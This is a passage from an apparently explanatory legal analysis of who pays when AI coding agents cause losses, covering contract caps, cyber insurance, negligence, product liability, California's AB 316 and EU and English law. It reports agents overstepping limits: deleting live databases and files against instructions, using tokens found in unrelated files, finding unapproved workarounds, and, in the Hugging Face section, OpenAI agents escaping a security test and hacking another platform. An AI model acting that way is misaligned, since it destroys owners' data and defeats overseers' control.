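Gross negligence usually means an extreme departure from ordinary care. A model's unexpected mistake would rarely qualify. Continuing to advertise a safety control without a warning, after the vendor knew it had stopped working, would be more likely to qualify. If an Anysphere customer proved gross negligence, the liability cap would no longer apply, but the exclusion for lost data would.

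Anthropic's business terms make no exception, but the law may require one. California law governs the terms for customers outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, and it doesn't let a party contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In 2007 California's Supreme Court also refused to enforce a release from liability for future gross negligence, in a case about a city's summer camp for disabled children. It is less certain whether that ruling protects a company that accepted a cap on liability rather than a complete release. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the same court held that parties can still limit damages for a pure breach of contract.

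In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many limits in a business's standard terms to be reasonable. Courts consider the parties' bargaining power, whether the customer had alternatives, and whether the supplier could insure against the loss. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software cost a council about £1.3 million. The supplier had capped its liability at £100,000 although it had £50 million of insurance, and the courts found the cap unreasonable. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap equal to the price paid because two experienced companies had negotiated the contract.

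German law is stricter about standard terms, even between businesses. A supplier can't use them to exclude liability for gross negligence. If it breaks an essential obligation through ordinary carelessness, it generally can't limit its liability below the typical, foreseeable damage. A cap of a few hundred euros for a tool that works on live databases would probably fail. The court would then strike out the whole clause, leaving the supplier with unlimited liability. A customer that negotiates the cap individually may lose this protection, because the rules apply only to standard terms.

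An owner in London or Munich still may not be able to rely on its own country's rules. Anthropic contracts with customers in the UK, Switzerland and the EEA through an Irish company, under Irish law, with arbitration in Dublin. Anysphere chooses Texas law and Texas courts unless the customer's own country prohibits it. Courts generally respect such choices in contracts between businesses in different countries. The British and German tests are therefore more useful against a local contractor, such as the clinic's IT firm, than against a foreign vendor.

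Consumers are better protected. In the EU and the UK, an unfair standard term doesn't bind them, and they generally keep the mandatory protection of their home country even if the contract names another country's law. In the UK, a consumer can also claim repair or compensation if digital content damages their files because the supplier didn't take reasonable care. Anthropic acknowledges in its consumer terms that some of its exclusions may not apply everywhere. Some statutory claims, including certain product liability claims, can't be excluded by any contract.

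Time limits can defeat a claim before anyone considers the cap. Anysphere gives customers one year from the event to start a federal claim and two years for a state one. Anysphere and Anthropic both require customers to attempt an informal settlement first.

### When a contractor or employee ran the agent

The clinic's freelance engineer might use the IT firm's Cursor account or his own. If he uses the firm's account, the firm is responsible for what he does, because Anysphere counts contractors as a customer's authorised users. The firm can claim against Anysphere, subject to the exclusions and the cap.

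If he uses his own account, he is the customer, so he has the contractual claim against Anysphere and is subject to the cap. The clinic and the IT firm have no contractual claim. They also never agreed to the cap, so it may not limit a negligence claim they bring, though such a claim has its own obstacles.

Under Anysphere's terms, someone who uses Cursor for a company that has a business agreement is covered by that agreement, so an employee's use of a personal account at work may still involve the employer. The same question could arise for a contractor working for such a company.

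The clinic's best claim is probably against the IT firm, though the firm's contract may cap its liability. The freelancer may owe the IT firm compensation but be unable to pay it, so professional liability insurance can matter more than his legal responsibility. Before work starts, the clinic could require the IT firm to state which agents it will use and through whose accounts, to accept responsibility for their actions, and to keep its insurance in force.

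An employer is much less likely to recover its losses from an employee. California generally requires employers to reimburse employees for losses that result directly from doing their jobs. German courts free employees from liability for slight carelessness, divide the loss between employer and employee for ordinary negligence, and usually hold employees fully liable only for gross negligence. An employee who approved one misleading prompt after fifty harmless ones would have a strong defence under either approach.

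An employee on a personal Claude subscription has also personally promised to indemnify Anthropic. If Anthropic enforced that promise over work the employer had asked for, the employee could try to pass the bill to the employer. If that succeeded, the employer would pay for Anthropic's defence as well as bearing its own loss.

### What a buyer can ask for

A customer buying a few subscriptions online has to accept the standard terms. Clifford Chance thinks large customers can negotiate specific warranties, wider indemnities, higher liability caps and the right to audit the agent, and it expects vendors to become more flexible, as they did with cloud software. Goryachev describes buyers asking for a record of every step the agent took and 30 to 60 days' notice before the vendor changes the model.

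The table includes some of these and others that follow from the incidents. The objections are ones a vendor could reasonably raise.

| Clause | What it would give the owner | The vendor's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of restoring data counts as direct loss | A claim that survives the exclusion of consequential loss | The customer could have kept a backup |
| A separate, higher cap for destroyed data | Compensation closer to the actual damage | One faulty model update could produce thousands of claims at once |
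| A warranty that named approval controls will work | A clear breach if a deletion bypasses them | The customer can switch the controls off |
| An indemnity for outsiders' claims over the agent's actions | Cover if the owner's customers sue | The customer chose the task and the access |
| Complete logs, kept for a set period | Evidence of what the agent did | Storage costs, and privacy |
| Notice before a change of model | Time to test the new one | Urgent safety fixes can't wait |

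The vendor's strongest argument is that it controls neither the agent's access nor the customer's backups. A business selling $40 subscriptions would struggle to insure every database its customers chose to connect. Anthropic states in its consumer terms that it wouldn't offer the service on those terms without the limits on its liability. If an agent vendor's model developer will repay only a year's fees, a vendor that offers its customers a higher cap also has to cover the difference itself.

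These arguments are much less convincing against a warranty that the vendor's own controls work. The vendor designs and tests those controls, and advertises them as a reason to buy. The warranty can exclude cases in which the customer disabled them, and it needn't cover the model's judgement. A buyer with limited bargaining power should probably ask for this warranty before asking for a liability cap of several million dollars.

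Buyers also ask for an emergency stop. Goryachev gives target times of under five minutes for routine work and under one minute for anything that handles money. A stop that met these targets would still do little to limit a fast deletion. The script in the 48,218-file case ran for 103 seconds, so at a steady rate it would have deleted about 58% of the files in the first minute.

The negotiated wording has to go into a document that overrides the standard terms. In Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, the order form takes precedence. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that Anysphere's tool, Cursor, was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, after SpaceX bought the company. Anysphere was still the contracting party on 4 December. An owner preparing a claim should name the company in the contract, which may differ from the one shown in the tool.

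### Whether a cyber policy covers the loss

Cyber insurance can pay for the owner's own losses, such as lost income and the cost of restoring data, and for claims by outsiders. Each part of the policy has a trigger, the kind of event that must happen before the insurer pays. Wordings vary, so whether a loss is covered depends on the definitions in the owner's policy.

A common trigger for insurance cover is a security breach involving "unauthorised access". The insurer of a firm like PocketOS could argue that no such access occurred, because Railway accepted a genuine token that the firm had created. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in 2015, in *Universal American v. National Union*. A health insurer had lost more than $18 million when healthcare providers submitted false claims through its computer system. Its policy covered the fraudulent entry of data, but the court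 decided that this applied to hackers and not to authorised users who entered false information.

The owner could answer that the token authorised access to domain settings but not the deletion of a volume. This argument again relies on the difference between permission and authority, and whether it succeeds depends on the policy. Some policies also cover "unauthorised use", or use of a system in an unauthorised manner, which describes the agent's behaviour much better. The ruling in *Universal American* concerned a fraud policy with different wording, so it suggests how a court might reason but doesn't settle the question.

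The owner often has a better claim under system failure cover, which pays for an unplanned outage that nobody caused deliberately. Many cyber policies offer it, sometimes as an extra with a lower limit, and some expressly include mistakes by the people running the system. If the policy requires human error, the owner may need to point to a person's mistake, such as creating a token with too much access or leaving it in a readable file. This gives the owner a reason to emphasise its own carelessness to the insurer while denying it to the vendor, but the two accounts must be consistent.

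Other conditions can reduce or defeat a claim. Cover for lost income usually starts only after a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours. If another company hosts the database, the owner can claim for lost income only if the policy also covers outages at that company. The loss of a folder of lecture notes, if it doesn't interrupt operations, may be covered only for the cost of restoring the data.

| Loss | Security breach cover | More promising cover |
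|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a live database with a valid token | Doubtful, unless the policy covers unauthorised use | System failure and data restoration |
| A prompt injection makes the agent leak a client list | Stronger, because an outsider caused the leak, though the outsider never logged in | Privacy liability |
| The agent pays the wrong supplier by mistake | Unlikely | Probably none, since crime cover usually requires fraud or theft |
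| The agent sells goods below cost | No | None; insurers treat it as a business loss |

An insurer that pays can usually take over the owner's claim against the vendor. It gets no better rights than the owner had, so the vendor's liability cap applies to the insurer as well.

### Exclusions and new policies in 2026

Goryachev reports that insurers added exclusions for AI claims to their 2026 policy forms. The best-known come from Verisk, whose standard wordings many US insurers use. In January 2026, Verisk introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance, which covers a business against claims by outsiders. One, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. Another, CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.

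These exclusions make little difference to an owner whose agent has deleted the owner's records. General liability insurance doesn't pay for the owner's own losses, and Verisk's standard form had long left electronic data out of its definition of tangible property. The exclusions matter more if an agent defames a competitor or sends a machine a command that injures somebody.

An exclusion in professional liability insurance could do more damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted one for professional liability and directors' policies that excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. If the clinic's IT firm had that exclusion, its insurer could refuse to pay for the agent's deletion, and the clinic might have a valid claim against a firm that couldn't afford to pay it. A client should ask its contractor for the policy's exclusions as well as a certificate of insurance.

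Several companies now sell insurance written for AI. In 2025 Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Munich Re has insured AI vendors' performance promises for years. If an agent deletes an owner's database, a policy for legal claims doesn't pay unless someone sues the owner, and insurance for a vendor's promise helps only if the vendor made one. An owner comparing policies should ask whether they cover its own restoration costs after an authorised agent makes a mistake.

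### What insurers ask about approval

Cyber insurers commonly ask applicants whether they keep backups separate from their main systems and whether staff confirm new bank details by phone. Both questions matter more once an agent can delete files or pay invoices. Insurers that specialise in AI go further. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, bases its cover on audits against its own standard, AIUC-1, which includes restrictions on agents' tool calls and human review of high-risk output.

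An owner who answers these questions falsely can lose the policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, alleging that the firm had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to void the policy.

A firm could easily make the same mistake about human approval. Its manager might write that a person approves every deletion, because that is the company's rule. Meanwhile, its engineers might run their agents with approval prompts switched off, as happens in many Claude Code sessions. Before signing, the manager should check the settings on the engineers' machines and describe a control as mandatory only if the engineers can't turn it off.

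## Testing a claim in negligence or product liability

An owner who can recover little under its contracts may sue in tort, which compensates people for wrongs whether or not they have a contract with whoever caused the loss. To succeed in negligence, the owner has to prove that somebody was careless. Product liability requires proof that a product was defective, but often doesn't require proof of carelessness.

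No owner appears to have recovered money from a model developer or agent vendor, in any publicly reported judgment or settlement, for damage that the owner's own agent caused. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes Jer Crane as writing after the PocketOS deletion that he had contacted legal counsel, but no lawsuit seems to have followed. Companies often keep settlements confidential, so a vendor may have paid an owner privately. For now, an owner has to argue from general rules and from cases on other subjects.

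### Duty and breach

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty is usually the easiest to prove when the loss is an injury or damaged property. Under California's general rule, as summarised in a bill analysis (California Legislature, 2025), everyone is responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person brought the harm on themselves. A company that sells a tool for changing live systems can foresee that a badly designed tool will damage those systems.

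Breach means failing to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes explain it with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Write *B* for the cost of a precaution, *P* for the probability of an accident without it, and *L* for the loss if the accident happens. Leaving out the precaution is careless when

$$B < P \times L$$

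Suppose soft delete would cost a cloud host $5 per customer a year and prevent an accident that each customer has a 1 in 2,000 chance of suffering, at an average loss of $50,000. The expected loss is $50,000 ÷ 2,000 = $25 per customer, so the host should have paid the $5. Courts rarely have such precise numbers, but the formula is still a good guide to the evidence an owner needs. The vendor or host usually holds most of that evidence.

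PocketOS would have a fairly good argument against Railway. Railway's dashboard already had a soft delete, so the precaution was available and presumably affordable, and an employee had written on the support forum that the API lacked one. Railway fixed the API within days, but American courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove carelessness, because that would discourage repairs. They may admit the repair for another purpose, such as showing that it was feasible if Railway denied that.

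PocketOS could cite an earlier incident in a claim against Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Raj writes in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds* that in December 2025 a Cursor agent deleted files and shut down programs that were running after its user had told it not to run anything. If Anysphere knew of that incident, it would have more difficulty arguing that it could not have foreseen another destructive command.

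Carelessness by the model developer is harder to prove. No developer knows how to train a model that never oversteps, so the owner would have to identify a step that this developer skipped and a careful one would have taken. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 could help either side. It described the model finding unapproved workarounds, which is evidence both that Anthropic knew of the risk and that it warned people.

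An owner can't recover damages in negligence if everyone took reasonable care and the agent caused the loss anyway. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises the same problem for harm to outsiders and asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if care can't eliminate the risk.

### Causation when the agent might have done it anyway

The owner also has to show that the loss would probably not have happened but for the breach. This is easy to show if the breach was a lack of soft delete, because with it PocketOS could have restored its volume on the Friday evening. It is much harder to show if the claim is that the vendor should have given the model better safety instructions, because the same agent can behave differently each time it attempts a task.

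Repeated tests could provide an answer. Imagine that experts run the task 100 times with the original instructions and the agent deletes the database in 20 runs. With better instructions it does so in three. If the better instructions never cause a deletion that would not have happened otherwise, the probability that they would have prevented this one is

$$\frac{0.20 - 0.03}{0.20} = 0.85$$

At 85%, the owner meets the usual civil standard of more likely than not. If the better instructions had reduced the deletions only to 12, the figure would be 40% and the claim would fail, even though the vendor had been careless. Courts have accepted, with some caution, similar reasoning about the risks of drugs and chemicals.

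Such a test requires the same model, and developers retire old versions. An owner who expects to sue should therefore write to the vendor early and ask it to preserve the model, the system prompt and the settings.

### Damage and the economic loss rule

Many negligence claims over agents will fail because the loss is purely financial. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks, which had to remove a batch of metal from its furnace. The owner recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the lost profit on that batch. It could not recover £1,767 in profit on four more batches it would have processed if the power had stayed on, because that loss did not follow from damage to its property.

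Many US states apply a similar economic loss rule. Courts justify it mainly on the grounds that one careless act can cost thousands of people money and that businesses can deal with financial risks in their contracts. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a leaking gas storage facility couldn't recover the income they lost when residents moved out. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), it applied the rule to bar a negligence claim that arose from the parties' contract.

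If an agent buys the wrong goods or sells too cheaply, the rule applies almost exactly, with limited exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant recovered lost profits from a builder who was slow to finish work on its premises, although the restaurant's landlord had hired him. The dental clinic could compare itself to the restaurant in a claim against the freelance engineer, because he was working on the clinic's own database and his mistake was bound to affect the clinic. The comparison is weaker for a claim against the coding-tool company, which sells to thousands of customers and may never have heard of the clinic. The rule also doesn't generally protect a company that lied about its product, for instance by advertising a safety control it knew didn't work.

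### Whether deleted data is property

If a deleted database counts as damaged property, the owner can claim the cost of recreating it and the resulting lost profits. American courts have disagreed on whether it does, partly because they were deciding different questions.

New York's highest court held in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) that a claim for conversion, the wrongful taking of property, can cover electronic records as well as paper ones. That is good authority that data can be property, but conversion requires an intentional act, and a vendor whose agent makes a mistake hasn't intended to take anything. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeal court held that a firm whose database was lost through an operator's error had suffered no "direct physical loss". The court was interpreting an insurance policy, so a judge in a negligence case could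 distinguish it, but the facts are uncomfortably close to those of an agent deleting data.

*Transport Corporation of America v. IBM* (1994) is a closer legal analogy. After a trucking company's disk drive failed, a federal appeals court applying Minnesota law barred the company's tort claims. When a product damages only itself, the buyer can generally sue only in contract, and the court treated the data on the drive as part of the computer system the company had bought rather than as separate property.

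PocketOS could answer that its database was never part of Cursor. In *Saratoga Fishing v. Martinac* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that a net and a small boat the first owner had added to a fishing vessel were separate from the vessel. A database that PocketOS built and kept on another company's servers is at least as separate from a coding tool. The argument is weaker against Railway than against Anysphere, because Railway supplied the storage that held the data, but PocketOS would have better evidence of carelessness against Railway.

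German courts have treated deleting files from someone's own disk as damage to the disk. That reasoning would help a person whose agent emptied a folder on their laptop more than a firm whose records were on a cloud host's machine.

### Whether an agent is a product

A product liability claim for lost data faces the same difficulty, because most US states apply the economic loss rule there too. A court must also decide whether software is a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law defines products mainly as tangible things, but includes other things that people buy and use in a similar way. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court decided that the ideas in a mushroom guide were not a product, but suggested in passing that software that fails to work as designed might be one.

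The best-known decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by the mother of a boy who died by suicide after using a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

More decisions may follow. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) asserts negligence and strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, San Francisco's Superior Court is coordinating similar cases over harm attributed to ChatGPT, including a death. A decision that ChatGPT is a product would help owners, but it wouldn't settle whether they can recover for lost data.

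A coding agent may be easier to classify than a chatbot, because the complaint is about a command it sent, such as a deletion, and a court doesn't have to decide whether that command is speech. The vendor would argue that it sells a service, since the model runs on the vendor's servers and changes every few weeks. But a mass-market tool sold to everyone on identical terms resembles a product more than a consultant's advice does. Railway's hosting is closer to a service.

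Business buyers may also be unable to claim strict liability. In *Kaiser Steel v. Westinghouse* (1976), a California appeal court refused to apply it between two large companies that had negotiated over the product and the risk of loss. A small firm that clicked "accept" could argue that its case is different because it never negotiated anything.

### How a court would judge the design

California uses two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Many other states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design.

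When a claim rests on a missing confirmation step, the alternative design has to require something the agent doesn't have, such as approval from the owner's phone. Raj reports Crane's complaint that Railway never asked anyone to type "DELETE" before removing the volume, but an agent can type that word too.

Even then, the vendor or host could use Anthropic's study of permission prompts against the owner. If the owner's staff were no more careful than the testers, a prompt would have had about a one in seven chance of preventing the loss, well short of more likely than not. The owner could dispute whether that figure applies to people guarding their own firm's records, but would do better to argue that the product needed an automatic check or a soft delete.

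The consumer expectations test suits a claim that a model ignored a stated rule, because a user who tells an agent not to run anything will reasonably expect it to run nothing. California's Supreme Court has limited that test to products whose safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience, and the vendor would argue that a language model isn't such a product. The vendor would also point to its warnings that the agent makes mistakes.

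Under the risk-benefit test, the owner's stronger claim is that the vendor relied on the model to enforce a limit that ordinary software could have enforced. A claim that the vendor ought to have built a perfectly obedient model is weaker, because no such model exists. Replit's code freeze fits the stronger claim well, because separate databases later gave the protection that repeated warnings to the agent had not. PocketOS has a weaker case on this point, because the detailed rule its agent quoted covered only git commands.

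### How the owner's own carelessness reduces the claim

Under comparative fault, a court reduces the owner's compensation by the owner's share of the blame. California applies this rule in negligence and strict product liability, and even an owner who was mostly at fault can recover part of the loss. Texas law, which applies under Anysphere's terms, generally bars a claimant who was more than 50% responsible from recovering anything. Maryland is one of the few states where any carelessness by the owner that contributed to the loss normally defeats a negligence claim.

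The table assumes a loss of $100,000, with the rest of the fault lying with the defendant.

| Owner's share of fault | California | Texas | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 30% | $70,000 | $70,000 | Nothing |
| 60% | $40,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

A vendor will blame the owner for a token with too much access, a password in a readable file, or approval prompts that the owner switched off. The owner can reply that the vendor was partly responsible. An owner accused of supervising the agent too loosely has a good answer if it kept the default settings, and one that approved a misleading prompt can blame the wording.

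A missing backup increases the loss but doesn't cause the deletion. A court might include it in the owner's share of fault or refuse to compensate the part of the loss that a backup would have avoided. Having only a three-month-old backup would probably have counted against PocketOS if Railway hadn't recovered the data.

### What California's AB 316 changes

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a defence similar to the one Air Canada tried in *Moffatt*. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the bill added, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The section defines AI as any system that works out from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments, which includes a coding agent.

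The law firm Baker Botts describes AB 316's prohibition as "narrow but targeted". That fits the text better than "simple but powerful guardrail", the description given by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). AB 316 doesn't give anyone a new claim, so an owner must still prove duty, breach, causation and damage, or a defect. Defendants keep every other defence and can bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

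If California law governed a claim by PocketOS, Anysphere couldn't defend itself just by saying that the agent had decided on its own to delete the volume. It could still argue that nobody would have expected an agent to take a token from an unrelated file, that Railway's API was the real cause, and that PocketOS should have kept the token somewhere safer.

A defendant can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen what the agent would do, but this comes close to the barred defence that the agent did it and so the defendant isn't responsible. A court will have to decide how different the two arguments are. The foreseeability argument also gets weaker with each published incident.

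The word "used" means that AB 316 can also apply to owners. If a car rental firm sued PocketOS over its lost bookings, PocketOS couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. It could still blame Anysphere or Railway, but it presumably couldn't assign part of the fault to the agent, because the agent is neither a person nor an entity.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach

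The first prominent lawsuit to rely on AB 316 concerns harm to an outsider. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law and cites AB 316 to stop the company from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

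LASST isn't the company that OpenAI's agents attacked. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, arguing that it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. It wants an injunction restricting how OpenAI operates, so the court may never have to value a loss or consider the economic loss rule.

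The case could still show how far AB 316 reaches. The computer crime claim requires proof that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems. Even if AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, that doesn't prove what anyone at OpenAI knew. LASST therefore alleges that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "willful blindness", and cites OpenAI's decision to disable the agents' cyber guardrails. An owner suing in negligence would have an easier task because it would have to prove carelessness, not knowledge.

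California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants an injunction, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves.

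Foreseeability is central to the state's argument. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The complaint adds that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents, and that not all 80 were successful attacks. If the court accepts earlier incidents as proof of foreseeability, owners could ask for vendors' internal records of agents' mistakes.

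The complaint also describes an agent that escaped during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until people stepped in. An owner could make the same argument about a vendor whose monitoring detects a dangerous command but doesn't stop it.

The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state has singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. This reply doesn't disprove carelessness, since a whole industry can be careless, and it makes the problem sound more foreseeable. But a company whose precautions matched or exceeded its competitors' would have some evidence of reasonable care.

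Comparative fault may not come up in either case, because neither claimant is Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own investigators found two flaws in its software, one that exposed credentials and one that let the agents run their own code. OpenAI could rely on these flaws if Hugging Face sued for damages. By 17 November, no court had decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

### Why the new EU directive helps few businesses

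The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) at first looks much more promising for owners. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly counts software, including cloud software, as a product. It also lists the destruction of data as damage and forbids contract terms that limit or exclude liability.

Articles 5 and 6 of the directive remove most of this for businesses. The directive covers only damage suffered by a natural person (a human being), so a company has no claim of its own. Data is also covered only if it is "not used for professional purposes", so a sole trader, though a natural person, couldn't claim for a deleted customer list.

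| Lost data | Is the owner a natural person? | Is the data free of professional use? | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's customer database | No | No | None |
| A professor's lecture notes | Yes | No | None |
| Family photographs | Yes | Yes | Possible, if the agent was defective |

A professor's lecture notes would be excluded because of their professional use, even if the professor also shared them with a daughter who was studying law. The directive's rule for physical property is less strict, excluding it only if the owner uses it exclusively for work. The European Commission's original proposal, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* reproduces, would have applied the same rule to data.

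Family photographs qualify, but the claim may be small. The directive covers material losses, including the cost of restoring data, so if a technician can recover the pictures for €600, the owner can claim €600. If the pictures can't be recovered, there may be no restoration cost to claim, and compensation for distress depends on national law. An owner who can restore them from a backup for free has suffered no material loss.

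The directive also excludes liability for purely financial loss on its own, so it wouldn't help someone whose shopping agent overspent. Data protection law covers leaks instead.

The test for a defect suits the remaining claims about agents rather well. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A warning alone can't make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes from a lack of concentration, so a person who clicked "approve" on the fiftieth prompt of the day without paying attention could rely on that rule.

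The agent vendor would count as the manufacturer, and the model developer could be liable for a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the person can also claim against its EU importer or authorised representative. Free, open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it commercially, so a user of OpenClaw might have nobody to sue. The owner's carelessness can reduce the award. An outsider's wrongdoing can't reduce it if the product was defective, which would help the victim of a prompt injection.

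The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, a date that is hard to apply to software that changes constantly. The vendor of an agent first sold in 2025 will argue that the old 1985 rules apply, and those don't list lost data as damage. The owner could answer that a later update made the agent a new product, because the directive describes substantially modified products as "essentially new". Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, an update counts as a substantial modification only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in an unforeseen way and also changes or increases the danger. A switch to a far more capable model might qualify, but a routine correction wouldn't.

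Businesses might have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022. It would have covered fault-based claims brought by companies as well as individuals. Once a claimant had proved that the defendant was careless, a court could in some cases have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after seeing no prospect of agreement, so a European firm without a contract claim depends mainly on its country's ordinary law of negligence.

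### English law

The most detailed official account of English law on this subject is a statement on liability for AI harms that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of legal experts, published in July 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the group, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It isn't binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes, but a court would probably take it seriously.

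It concludes that existing law can generally resolve most disputes. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) reports that professionals may be liable for using AI carelessly, which would support the dental clinic's claim against its IT firm. The article also reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. An owner suing a developer would therefore have to argue that an agent's deletion of live data is now foreseeable.

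Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives an example close to owner-harm. A retailer's AI system badly underestimates demand before Christmas, and the retailer loses millions in sales. That loss is purely financial, like the lost profit on the four unprocessed batches in *Spartan Steel*. English courts generally allow a negligence claim for such a loss only when the defendant assumed responsibility to the claimant, as an adviser might. The retailer would therefore depend mainly on its contracts.

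A deleted database isn't clearly different. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal decided that no one could physically possess a publisher's subscriber database. The dispute was about whether a contractor could keep the data until the publisher paid its bill. The judges weren't asked whether deleting the data would be damage to property, but a defendant would still cite the case.

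Strict liability is unlikely to help. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports the UKJT's view that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to AI in a physical product, such as a robot, but probably not to pure software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, intends to review the Act, including how it applies to software. Extending the Act to software wouldn't by itself help a business, because the Act covers property damage only if the property is for private use.

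The UKJT sees little general difficulty in testing causation by asking whether the loss would have happened but for the breach. Mills & Reeve describe a harder situation, in which several factors contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway, such as when an agent deletes a database just as a faulty script was about to erase it. The UKJT thinks courts could use the alternative tests they already apply to such cases. It also expects the owner's own carelessness to reduce compensation in the usual way, but considers non-commercial users less likely to have been careless. On that view, a court would be more likely to find carelessness in a firm that gave an agent an unrestricted token than in a parent who let one sort family photographs.

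## Dividing the loss: one incident worked through

In an invented case, a furniture wholesaler asks its coding agent to fix a fault in a test system. The agent finds a token that gives access to the whole hosting account and uses it to delete the live database, which also deletes the backups. The wholesaler loses $400,000. It pays the agent vendor $40 a month and the platform provider $200 a month, and each company's terms cap its liability at 12 months' fees, which is $480 for the vendor and $2,400 for the platform provider. A jury assigns 50% of the fault to the wholesaler, for the token and the lack of a separate backup, 20% to the vendor, for letting the agent run the command unchecked, and 30% to the platform provider, for making the deletion immediate and permanent.

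If the caps hold, the wholesaler gets at most $2,880 ($480 + $2,400) and bears at least $397,120. It may get nothing, because the exclusions for lost data apply before the caps. Under pure comparative fault without caps, the vendor would owe $80,000, the platform provider would owe $120,000, and the wholesaler would bear the remaining $200,000. If the economic loss rule barred its tort claims, the wholesaler would bear all $400,000, less anything it could recover under its contracts.

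The vendor's liability is capped at 0.12% of the loss and the platform provider's at 0.6%. While those caps stand, each company pays only its capped amount, whether the jury assigns it 2% of the fault or 50%. The wholesaler's lawyers should therefore find out whether they can defeat the caps before they spend money arguing about shares of fault.

### What one point of fault is worth

Without caps, a difference of one percentage point in the claimant's share of fault can decide the case. Texas bars a claimant who was more than 50% at fault, while Tennessee bars one who was 50% at fault or more.

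| Wholesaler's share of fault | Pure comparative fault | Texas | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | $204,000 | $204,000 | $204,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $200,000 | Nothing |
| 51% | $196,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

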